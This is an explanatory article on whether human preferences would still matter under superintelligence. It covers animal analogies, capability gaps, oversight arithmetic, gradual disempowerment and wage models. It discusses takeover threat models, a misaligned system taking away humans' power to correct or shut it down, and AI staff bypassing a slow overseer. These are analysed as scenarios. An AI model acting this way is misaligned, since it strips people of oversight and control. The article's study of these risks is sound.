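# Human obsolescence under superintelligence: the gerbil analogy and whether human preferences would keep mattering

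## What the gerbil analogy says

Human obsolescence is a state in which humans may survive but nothing important depends on their work, understanding or decisions. People discuss it mainly in connection with superintelligence, an AI system or society of AI systems that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. According to the gerbil analogy, humans would be to superintelligence what gerbils are to humans, unable to understand or influence the world that determines their fate.

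A pet gerbil's survival can depend on things it knows nothing about. Its tank stays in the spare room only while its owner keeps up the mortgage, which depends on the owner's job and on an interest rate that a committee sets in another city. A power station keeps the room warm, and a vet trims the gerbil's front teeth when they overgrow. Nobody could explain the mortgage to the gerbil, because it has no concept of debt, money or next year. It also has no say in the interest rate, the electricity supply or its own dental treatment.

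The gerbil analogy combines two claims: that the weaker mind cannot understand what is going on, and that it cannot change it. Both are true of gerbils, which makes them easy to confuse, but neither follows from the other. A newborn baby understands nothing about employment law, yet its crying changes how both its parents work. A patient who could not name one step of an operation can still refuse it. Conversely, a prisoner may understand the statute, the sentence and the judge's reasoning and still have to serve every day of the sentence.

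Yudhanjaya (2024), in *The Fate of the Gorillas*, argues that the world economy already stands to people roughly as people stand to gorillas. Nobody can understand all of its processes, economists explain collapses after the fact, and even states that try to steer it have to give way to market shocks. An economy may not be an intelligence at all (Yudhanjaya counts it as one by treating intelligence as power over the material world), but it is still a decent example of people losing some, though not all, of their influence because they don't understand a system. A central bank that failed to foresee a crash can still cut rates the next morning. Shopkeepers and central bankers also help make the economy work, as Yudhanjaya points out, whereas a gerbil does not help run the household.

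Incomprehension does make some kinds of influence harder to keep. In *AGI Analogies* (2018), two cats agree never to run across a room, and a person with a laser pointer immediately gets them to break the pact. The cats don't recognise this as an attack, because no cat has ever tempted another that way. Nobody can guard against a method they can't recognise, so if the comprehension claim is true, it is some evidence for the influence claim.

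In a contrary example from the same essay, cows obtained food, housing and protection from humans without understanding anything about them, because they were good to eat. This is a kind of influence, though not on terms a cow would choose, and corn, which has no preferences, did even better by the same measure. So a creature can shape what a stronger party does even when its preferences count for nothing. The dispute over superintelligence is about a narrower kind of influence, in which what humans want affects what happens.

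### The other animals

The gerbil version has no known author. The "Gerbil Objection" in Aaronson (2013), *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, is part of an argument about free will. Aaronson imagines an AI that passes for human in correspondence, running on a fully deterministic computer connected to a gerbil in a box. The gerbil's nervous system amplifies quantum fluctuations, which gives the combined system a kind of uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. If freedom required that kind of uncertainty, the AI would lose its freedom whenever someone unplugged the gerbil, which seems absurd. The argument doesn't depend on how little the gerbil understands.

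The gerbil analogy belongs to an older family of comparisons. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed by a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863, Butler proposed that people were creating their own successors. He argued that machines were developing much as species do, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection, and that humans would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build the next generation. This dependence would last only until machines could reproduce on their own. Butler thought that day was remote, but he noticed that people were keen to bring it about and that machinery already helped to make machinery. The letter nonetheless ends by calling for war to the death on machines of every sort.

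The horse and the dog, unlike the gerbil, represent mutual dependence. Butler's humans have lost status but remain indispensable. It is unclear how long that would last. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, writes that AI increasingly writes the next version of itself. That applies to software, but chips, power stations and mines still require many people, so the dependence Butler relied on has weakened but not ended. Butler returned to the comparison in his later novel *Erewhon* and was harsher on those who took comfort in it, in a passage complaining that many people seem ready to accept so dishonourable a future because humans would probably be better off.

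*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, refers to *Erewhon*. Turing thought that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, since the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage. But he said people would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say, whereas a gerbil does not try to follow human conversation.

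More recent writers have chosen animals for other reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom chose gorillas, in a passage that Yudhanjaya quotes, because they are stronger than people, yet their fate depends more on people than on themselves. Humans have this power over gorillas because of their brains, so a machine with a better brain might gain the same power over humans. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) makes the point with lions and combines both gerbil claims in one sentence about humans playing a game that no lion could "respond to or even comprehend".

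Analogies with ants usually illustrate indifference. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport reports a version from an interview with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which people who build a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be aren't trying to kill the ants and have no feelings about them either way. The gerbil analogy differs because the gerbil has an owner who bought it, named it and takes it to the vet.

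Smith's animal is a pet rabbit that accidentally bit his finger. He observes that people keep pets smaller and weaker than themselves so that they can train them and, if necessary, restrain them. The bite needed only a plaster, but the same mistake by a tiger would have killed him. Smith worries that people have never had to apply this rule to intelligence and are about to break it. The human in his analogy is still the keeper, but has chosen an animal that may be too strong to restrain.

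None of these comparisons shows by itself that the relation would hold. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla comparison pictures helplessness without establishing which of the machine's capacities would produce it, or how those capacities would turn into power over people who resist. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, splits the chimpanzee version into much the same two claims, greater power and inscrutable conduct, and rejects the analogy as false in many ways. An animal comparison can still clarify what kind of relation someone has in mind, so the choice of animal matters a good deal.

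### How large a gap

Every version of the analogy relies on a capability gap, which is how far one agent exceeds another in speed, memory, skill and range of options. An agent can be ahead in some of these and not others. Yudhanjaya distinguishes faster intelligence, which does what people could do given enough time, from stranger intelligence, which responds in ways people cannot imagine, and describes superintelligence as both.

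*Superintelligence FAQ* gives an example in which only speed differs. A program that thinks exactly as Einstein did and makes one great discovery every five years would make one every week or so on a computer two hundred times faster. A physicist could, with effort, understand any one of these discoveries, but nobody could keep up with all of them. People would lose much of their influence over where physics goes, but they would still be far from the situation of the gerbil, which could not understand the discoveries even with more time. Greater speed might therefore be enough to support the claim about influence, but the claim about comprehension requires a difference in the kind of thought.

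Definitions of superintelligence differ on how complete a machine's advantage over humans must be. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes this definition and interprets it strictly, as superiority over every human in every intellectual domain. Bostrom's standard definition is looser and requires superiority only in "virtually all domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates the looser definition with a hypothetical system that beats humans in all but three of twenty domains. It uses "savant" for systems, such as pocket calculators and protein-folding predictors, that greatly exceed people in only one or a few domains.

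The three leftover domains might matter because, if people stayed better at a few things that something more powerful wanted done, they would have something to withhold. Other descriptions of superintelligence leave less room for this. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality for AI, asks whether human law could stay sovereign over entities that reason and act at speeds and scales "far beyond our comprehension and capacities". Anyone who defines superintelligence that way has assumed both gerbil claims without arguing for them.

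A gap between minds is also different from a gap between a mind and the arrangements that hold it in check. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the latter as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is the consequential capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what those systems do. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand. They also concede that a widening gap need not mean lost control, since the safeguards may have had margin to spare. The useful part is the second term. A gerbil has no regulators, auditors or monitoring software, and its control over its owner is about what its brain and teeth can achieve unaided. Humans have never relied on unaided brains to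 govern anything large. Whether institutions and tools can close part of the gap is a factual question that the gerbil, having neither, gives no help with.

### Obsolescence, disempowerment, extinction

If the gap did open, several different things might happen to people, and writers often lump them together. The simplest is extinction, in which no humans remain. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it. They allow that this could happen even if people survive and prosper materially. They add that delegation alone does not count, because people who hand most decisions to machines may still hold effective decision rights, keep replacements available and run institutions that can revise the arrangement.

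Human obsolescence overlaps with permanent disempowerment but is not the same. Butler's machine-tenders are disempowered but not obsolete, because everything would stop if they stopped working. Obsolescence can also be temporary. A generation might let its skills lapse until nothing important depended on it, and its grandchildren might relearn them and take the work back. Extinction requires neither obsolescence nor disempowerment, since a pandemic could wipe out a species even while the whole economy still depended on its labour.

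The gerbil is alive and often comfortable, but irrelevant to how the house is run. The analogy therefore describes obsolescence. It also partly describes permanent disempowerment, since a gerbil has no way to gain power, though it never had any to lose. The analogy of ants on a building site fits extinction better.

### Three ways to matter

An obsolete creature's preferences can still affect what happens to it. An owner who notices that a gerbil likes sunflower seeds may buy them. Judging whether human preferences would keep mattering therefore requires asking how they could matter, and there are at least three ways.

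Leverage is the ability to get one's way by acting, bargaining or withholding something others need. Striking workers have it, and so do Butler's humans. It doesn't require goodwill from the other side, but it ends when the other side finds a substitute.

Concern means that you matter because a more powerful agent cares about you. It requires no strength on your part and lasts as long as the agent cares. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses concern to explain why disempowered humans might survive. Once AI systems had a secure advantage, keeping humanity alive would take only a fraction of their resources, but they would still have to care enough to use that fraction. The essay suggests that training on human writing, or partly successful attempts to instil human values, might plausibly make them care that much.

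You matter through inheritance if a more powerful agent got its own goals from yours. A charity's trustees may still spend its money as the founder wished a century after the founder's death, when the founder can no longer bargain with them or benefit from their kindness. Either concern or inheritance can easily exist without the other. An AI system might look after humans tenderly while pursuing aims no human ever had, or it might carry on recognisably human projects with no interest in the humans still alive.

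The gerbil has little leverage. It can gnaw the bars or refuse its food, and the owner may well respond, but only out of concern for the gerbil, which a burglar in the same room would not have. The gerbil can rely only on that concern, and it has it by luck, since the same household might put down poison for mice. Even a devoted owner acts on a human idea of what is good for gerbils, which may be wrong. The gerbil also has no influence through inheritance. Humans and gerbils both like warmth and food because they descend from common ancestors, but gerbils' preferences did not shape human ones.

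Obsolescence would mean that humans lose their leverage, more or less by definition. Their preferences could still matter through concern or inheritance, which alignment is supposed to secure. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or people in general, want. Conitzer illustrates the usual idea with ants. Humans aligned with ants would do what the ants wanted, as understood through the ants' own concepts.

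Humans may be able to pass their goals on to their successors, which no animal in these comparisons could do. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, accepts the chimpanzee comparison as a reason for caution, since chimpanzees, given the choice, should have been careful about building humans. But he notes that chimpanzees did nothing intentionally to steer the evolution that produced humans, while humans will be able to control many aspects of how they build and empower new agents. Bostrom qualifies his gorilla comparison in the same way when he remarks that humans get to make the first move. Still, having some control over how a system is built is far from knowing how to give it human goals.

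## The view that human preferences would stop mattering

On the bleakest view of superintelligence, humans would have no equivalent of a gerbil's owner, and what they wanted would make no difference to anything, including whether they lived. The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Their claim covers superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, in which developers train a system on huge amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand.

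Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems come to exceed humans by a wide margin at nearly all cognitive work.
2. The systems then have options that humans cannot anticipate.
3. Humans therefore lose their leverage, and nothing they do, offer or withhold changes what the systems do.
4. The systems' goals give no weight to humans or to what humans want.
5. The systems use land, energy and raw materials for those goals, and this settles what happens to humans, without any malice.

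### How humans would lose their leverage

The wide margin between superintelligence and humans is a forecast, often based on what Good called an intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one, and so on. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that nobody has confirmed this empirically, and they accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of neglecting technical constraints. The rest of the argument is about what would follow if the margin were wide, so one can consider it without believing the forecast.

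Chess is often used to illustrate how a stronger side can have options that the weaker side can't anticipate. A beginner playing a chess engine can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the engine. The beginner can still predict who will win. So people's failure to think of a way a superintelligence could defeat them is weak evidence that no way exists. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies this reasoning to AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work). It treats deploying power-seeking AGIs as an unacceptable risk even if nobody can identify specifically how they would gain power.

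However, chess players start with equal pieces. A decent club player who starts with an extra queen and rook may well beat the same engine. Humans would start with control of the power stations, the armies and the courts, and the chess example doesn't show how large that advantage is.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humans to the Aztecs facing the conquistadors. The Aztecs had never seen horses, steel swords or cannon, so they could not have listed them among the dangers of a strange ship. But unfamiliar weapons were only one reason Cortés won. He also had tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities, and smallpox killed many of the Aztec capital's defenders. An AI system might recruit human allies too, but they would have some leverage for as long as it needed them.

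Humans could lose their leverage if AI systems overpower them or no longer need them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* addresses the first possibility, arguing that one side can gain many kinds of power, such as military power, only if the other loses it. Humans would also use whatever power they had to disable or correct a misaligned system, which would give the system a reason to take that power away. Having some leverage, but too little to prevent this, could therefore put people in danger.

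The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, lists questions that the book answers, including whether humans would still be valuable as trading partners. The hope that they would be has some support in the economic principle of comparative advantage. Suppose that in a day a system can make 100 units of steel or 100 of grain, while a person can make 1 of steel or 5 of grain. The system is better at making both, but it and the person both gain if it sells the person 1 unit of steel for 3 of grain. The system gives up only 1 unit of grain to make the steel, while the person would have to give up 5.

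However, the person needs a field. If a machine on that field could grow 50 units of grain a day, the system would gain 2 units by trading and 50 by taking the field. Trade protects people only if something stops the system from taking what they own. Comparative advantage can't provide that protection, because it assumes that both sides' property is already secure.

Another doubt is whether greater intelligence would give machines power over humans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith notes that human control over other species has limits and that intelligence may not be the best explanation for it. Large groups with shared institutions may matter more than clever individuals. If so, being cleverer than any one person would not be enough for a machine to take over humans' dominant position. But Carlsmith also notes that AI systems could form groups and develop their own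 technology.

### When a week becomes a year

Speed is the easiest part of the gap to quantify. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly expanding company. For a system running 50 times as fast as people, the conversion is as follows.

| Time for humans | Time for the system |
|---|---|
| One hour | About two days |
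| Eight hours' sleep | Nearly 17 days |
| One week | 50 weeks |
| Three months | 12.5 years |
| Four years | 200 years |

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a company whose staff operate 50 times faster than its chief executive. If they finish a plan on Monday morning and the chief executive reads it on Friday morning, 200 days have passed for them. Well-meaning staff would find ways to bypass an executive who is slow and often unavailable, and would transfer as many decisions as possible to themselves so that the company could run in real time. Clark finds the story "quite persuasive", and because nobody in it rebels, it shows how people might lose influence over AI systems that are not hostile to them.

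How much a human overseer misses depends on the number of AI workers as well as their speed. Suppose a reviewer works T minutes a day and spends m minutes on each decision, while n AI workers run at s times human speed and each makes d decisions per day of its own time. The reviewer can then check a fraction

f = T / (m × d × n × s)

of the decisions. Take an eight-hour day, five minutes per decision, ten decisions per worker per day and a speed of 50. A single AI worker makes 500 decisions while the reviewer checks 96, or about 19 per cent, and a team of six reviewers could keep up. With a thousand AI workers, one reviewer checks about one decision in 5,200. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that speed alone is manageable and that speed combined with cheap copying is not. Aguirre's earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* expects superintelligent systems to have both advantages. They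 could run hundreds of times faster than people and form groups larger and more effective than any human organisation.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the worry from companies to whole societies. It argues that an intelligence explosion would require people to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings far faster than existing institutions can work, without time for long deliberation or trial and error. Even a three-month public consultation, which is quick for a government, would give the systems under discussion the equivalent of more than twelve years to change.

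Fast thinking does not make concrete set any faster, though. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a whole job gains when only part of it speeds up. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

If thinking becomes 50 times faster, a project that spends nine-tenths of its time on thinking goes about 8.5 times faster, and one that spends half its time on thinking goes almost twice as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make them only 10 times and twice as fast. A system might do better by using the waiting time to plan, since good plans need fewer experiments. Writing software, trading shares and persuading people involve little waiting for physical work. But people who control a slow physical step, such as building a chip factory, would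 keep some leverage for as long as the systems needed that step.

People who are slow and badly informed can also stay in charge of faster organisations. Most shareholders never read the accounts, yet companies still pay dividends, partly because auditors and courts act on the shareholders' behalf. But an auditor able to keep up with a system 50 times faster than people would probably have to be another AI system. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analyses an interview in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun predicts something similar. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any system trying to manipulate them, which will block such attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. This might work, but people would be no better able to check the assistant's decisions than the attacker's, so whether it preserved human influence would depend on what the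 assistant was trying to do.

Aguirre defines meaningful human control of an AI system as the ability to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not have this control over a superintelligence, because they would be in a contest with something faster and more capable while commercial competition pushed them to hand over more decisions. He allows that control might be technically possible with formally verified systems, which come with a mathematical proof that they meet a specification, but this would require a near-complete reversal of how companies now develop AI.

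*Control Inversion* also claims that control would be impossible or meaningless even over a perfectly aligned superintelligence. This claim is about leverage, and it doesn't rule out the other ways human preferences could matter. In another illustration, Aguirre asks the reader to imagine being a newborn AGI that is loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left detailed notes, and it can answer one question a week. The AGI has to make many decisions on its own, so it is doubtful whether the fern is in control. But the AGI is still trying to do what the fern wants, so the fern's preferences matter a great deal even though it can't enforce them.

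### An IQ of 1,000

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane argue that humans would become "computationally irrelevant" once AI reached the equivalent of an IQ above 1,000, which they equate with a million times human problem-solving capacity. Humans would then account for 0.0001 per cent of total capacity. In their view, humans would still be competitors to an AI with an IQ of 200 but invisible to one with an IQ of 1,000. Their paper doesn't derive any of these numbers.

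IQ could not provide a derivation. The makers of an IQ test give it to a large sample of people, rank the results and assign scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. A score is therefore

IQ = 100 + 15z,

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average. Someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98 per cent of people. That does not make them 30 per cent more intelligent than average, because the scale has no zero and no unit of ability.

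An IQ of 200 corresponds to a z-score of about 6.7. On a normal distribution, roughly one person in 76 billion would score that high, and 76 billion is about nine times the world's population. An IQ of 1,000 corresponds to a z-score of 60, or about one person in 10^784. No population could contain such a person, so the score measures nothing. An IQ test could show that a machine did better than everyone who had ever taken it, but not how much more intelligent it was.

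The percentage also applies only to a single person compared with the machine. If a machine has a million times one person's capacity, that person contributes about 0.0001 per cent of their combined total. But by the same arithmetic, eight billion people would have 8,000 times the machine's capacity. For the figure to be true of humanity as a whole, there would have to be eight billion such machines, or one machine a million times as capable as everyone together. Capacities probably can't be added up like this anyway. For example, a thousand weak chess players are not equivalent to one grandmaster. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane concede that IQ measures performance on a particular kind of test and doesn't cover all forms of intelligence.

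Even if intelligence can't be reduced to numbers on a single scale, it is reasonable to claim that there may be a gap between humans and an AI system so large that nothing humans can do affects whether the system achieves its goals. Whether a particular system is that far ahead depends on whether it still needs human labour, whether people can shut it down and whether they can defend what they own.

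A large gap in intelligence isn't enough to make a superintelligence ignore humans. The gap between a vet and a gerbil is enormous, and the vet still examines the gerbil's teeth. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane describe the danger as absolute indifference "born of an insurmountable intellectual asymmetry". That asymmetry might explain how a system could ignore people without harm to itself, but it can't explain why the system would ignore them.

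### The premise about goals

If a system cared nothing for people but was not much more capable than they are, they could switch it off or refuse to supply it with electricity. The argument therefore needs both a large gap in capability and goals that leave humans out. But the gap removes only people's leverage, and the fern's preferences matter even though it has none. The claim about goals has to rule out both concern and inheritance, so the conclusion depends mostly on that claim.

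Pessimists also seem to argue from an AI's goals more often than from the intelligence gap alone. Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic, and sorted the pessimists' reasoning into 32 causal mechanisms. The most common was that a vastly more capable AI would pursue goals misaligned with human welfare and displace or destroy humanity, which 12 speakers argued in 14 chains of reasoning. Only 4 speakers, in 6 chains, argued that the intelligence gap itself leaves people unable to control, negotiate with or contest AI. The counts for all 32 mechanisms total 115 chains, so the two arguments make up about 12 and 5 per cent.

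The more common argument also relies partly on the gap in ability, but few speakers treated the gap as enough by itself. One optimist drew the opposite conclusion from it, arguing that beings with vastly different abilities would have no reason to fight over the same things.

These counts measure how often podcast guests made an argument, and popular arguments can be bad. The boundaries between mechanisms are also partly a matter of judgement. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted chains, but when models grouped the chains on existential risk, only about 74 per cent of the final mechanisms had support from both of the models that did the initial sorting. A more robust finding is that optimists and pessimists rarely disagreed about values. Causal claims accounted for about 40 per cent of their root disagreements, forecasts for 26 per cent and values for 11 per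 cent. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

In support of the view that the systems' goals would leave humans out, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, and do not understand what goes on inside. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane reply that this opacity reflects the complexity of neural networks and does not prove an autonomous strategy. They are right, but the argument does not depend on one. If developers cannot tell which goals their training has produced, they cannot be confident that the goals include human welfare. This still falls well short of showing that the goals would exclude it.

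A common way to close that gap is to argue that most possible goals have no place for humans, which Koçak and colleagues record as a step in the pessimists' most popular argument. This may well be true, but training does not pick goals at random, so the argument depends on which goals training tends to produce. Similarly, most strings of letters in a library are English sentences, even though most possible strings are not. The pessimists also need Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is false, a sufficiently intelligent system might work out for itself that it should treat people well.

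The premise also has to be very strong. A system whose goals differ from human ones in many ways might still give human preferences some weight, perhaps enough to give up the few resources needed to spare people. For human preferences to stop mattering, the system would have to give them no weight, or so little that other uses of those resources always outweighed them.

If it is, competition for resources could be enough to threaten human survival. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. A machine economy that began at the human level and doubled its power use every year would need all of that sunlight after about thirteen years. It would be competing with crops for light well before then. Humans could starve without anyone hating them, just as the builders in Yudkowsky's example had nothing against the ants.

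This assumes that the systems have goals that more energy always helps them achieve, and that they take the energy from Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss why an AI would not leave people alone when the universe is so large. One answer is that the systems would start on Earth, so its materials would be the nearest. Another is that people left alone might build a rival superintelligence. If a system did leave people alone, they might keep running their own affairs on Earth but have no say over what happened anywhere else. Their preferences would then still matter, but only within limits the system set.

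## The view that humans would be displaced without any takeover

Humans could also lose their leverage without any AI system trying to take it. Employers, governments and audiences might each switch to AI because it was cheaper or better, until they needed little from people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), their name for the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, the state and culture.

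They argue that these systems serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work. That need protects people even where they have no say. A factory owner has to pay enough for workers to turn up, and a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did the work of both workers and soldiers, that protection would disappear, and Kulveit and colleagues expect voting and consumer choice to weaken too.

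*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares this argument with Bales's account of three ways AI could disempower people. AI systems might dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining the future. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require domination. The paper also argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without controlling the AI systems, just as airline passengers can choose their destination without being able to fly the plane.

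### Three systems that need people

Most people have some say in what the economy produces because they earn wages and firms want that money. If firms could make everything without human workers, wages would buy a shrinking share of what firms produce, and they would have more reason to sell to one another instead of to people. A mining company might sell copper to a chip factory, which sells chips to the data centre that runs the mining company. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that competition would push firms this way even if everyone involved preferred to employ people. Once machines were much better at surgery, for example, putting a human surgeon in charge would look irresponsible.

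People might lose some influence while they still have jobs, so employment figures wouldn't show the loss. *Who's in Charge* (2026) points out that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Those teams could outcompete unaided workers by being more efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well.

For most of history, ordinary people had almost no control over their governments. Duvenaud thinks liberal democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had more productive economies and better armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from automated forces would not need its citizens for either. Citizens would also have far more time to protest, and Duvenaud expects governments to restrict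 their freedom to do so.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noticed a tension in the idea that people would lose their political power because they had become so good at making trouble. But people who are good at making trouble can still lack political power. A government has to bargain with striking miners because it needs the coal, but it can disperse protesters whose work it doesn't need.

States' need for people can't fully explain how they treat them, though. Many states pay pensions to people who will never work again and support severely disabled people who have never been able to work. Self-interest may explain some of this, because pensioners vote and workers expect to grow old, but some of it seems to come from concern for these people.

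The argument about culture is the hardest to state precisely. Beliefs and customs spread when people copy them, and Duvenaud thinks competition between groups used to eliminate the ones that harmed the people who held them. His extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting both violence and sex, although a crusade against them probably did more to end the sect than those beliefs did. AI systems could produce culture and pass it to one another without human involvement. An idea that harmed people might then keep spreading, because it would not harm the systems that spread it.

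### When every AI does what it is told

Humans can be displaced without any AI disobeying anyone. Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait, which producers knowingly make and viewers may regret watching. A producer who makes long educational films instead gets fewer views. Giving every producer an obedient AI would not change what the market rewards, and might only make the clickbait better. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a whole economy or state could similarly drift away from what people want even if each AI system in it met its operators' goals.

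The economy, the state and culture can normally correct one another to some extent. If employers stop paying people, voters can demand a tax on employers, and if the government ignores the voters, journalists and campaigners can embarrass it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that when people lose influence in one of these areas, the loss could spread to the others through the same connections. In a country where AI companies paid most of the tax, ministers might listen mainly to those companies. If the companies also produced most of what people watched, much of it might present handing decisions to AI as progress. Voters who absorbed that message wouldn't ask for the tax or regulation that would give them back some influence.

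The same connections could also protect people, who start out with the votes, the money and the media and could use each to defend the others. Duvenaud calls good advice from AI the biggest reason for hope, since AI systems that predicted disempowerment could help people vote and organise against it. He doubts that this would be enough, because many people can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, and governments might not let citizens have AI systems that would help organise an effective protest. He also doubts that the process would stay gradual, and thinks the most likely future is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover.

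### What would happen to wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what people would earn if AI could do all their work. He assumes that AGI, given enough computing power (compute), can do every kind of work that people now do, including physical work through machines. He also assumes that compute is limited at any one time but grows without bound, and that markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of compute are each paid what they add to output.

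Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. His examples of bottleneck work include energy, logistics and science, while supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. If only people could drive lorries, a shortage of drivers would eventually hold back everything else, so someone would use compute to automate the driving. Firms therefore automate all bottleneck work in the end, though people may still do some of it alongside AI.

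In the simplest version, with one kind of worker and only bottleneck work, long-run output is

Y = A × (Q + cH),

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to replicate one worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. An employer gains from a worker only the compute that the worker saves, so the wage is A × c. Labour's share of all income is

cH / (Q + cH).

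Suppose all workers together are worth 100 units of compute. If the economy also has 100 units of compute, workers get half of all income. With 900 units they get a tenth, and with 9,900 they get a hundredth, although their wages have not changed.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers, which would have to double 16 to 23 times to catch up. That would take 44 to 62 years if computing capacity kept doubling about every 2.7 years, as it did from 1980 to 2007. Brain capacity is a crude stand-in for the computing power needed to replicate someone's work, so these estimates shouldn't be taken seriously, but labour's share of income would fall towards zero if computing capacity kept growing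 for long enough, whatever the rate.

Wages can rise far above today's level even as their share of income shrinks to almost nothing. When Restrepo lets AI do scientific research too, better technology makes both workers and computers more productive. Technology and wages then grow at g/β, while output grows at g × (1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If g were 20 per cent a year and β were 2, wages would grow by 10 per cent a year and output by 30 per cent.

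According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that most human work will escape automation because it isn't important enough to replace. Restrepo himself says only that much of today's work "may never be automated". People who kept such jobs would earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because otherwise their employers would replace them.

How people fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate tasks one at a time as it becomes worthwhile, and workers can move gradually to other tasks. If compute is plentiful but nobody has worked out how to automate a task, the people who do it may earn a large premium, which they lose as soon as somebody succeeds.

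Restrepo's title refers to workers' loss of leverage. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped work today, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

### Horses and the ten-cent wage

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966, as *Learning more from horse employment history* recounts. Demand for horses had held up surprisingly well through earlier technologies. The railway between Liverpool and Manchester cut the number of daily coaches on the route from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But railways also created a lot of local haulage to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

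Tractors and motor vehicles were different because they could eventually do almost everything a horse could. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by about 87 per cent, from almost 26 million in 1920 to less than 3.4 million in 1958. The decline sped up, from 44 per cent over the two decades to 1940 to about 46 per cent in the next decade and more than 57 per cent in the eight years after that. In 1940 the average farm still had two work animals, and there was only one tractor for every four farms, so an observer could easily have concluded that horses had a secure future.

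Economists often reply that workers will always have a comparative advantage in something. The steel and grain example showed that this does not protect people from having their property taken. Even if nobody takes anything, comparative advantage does not guarantee a living. *Learning more from horse employment history* illustrates this with a horse that can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles a day, and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the horse ploughs an acre, the tractor can haul 10 more ton-miles. At 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse's work is worth 50 cents a day. If its feed and stabling cost 60 cents a day, the farmer will get rid of it.

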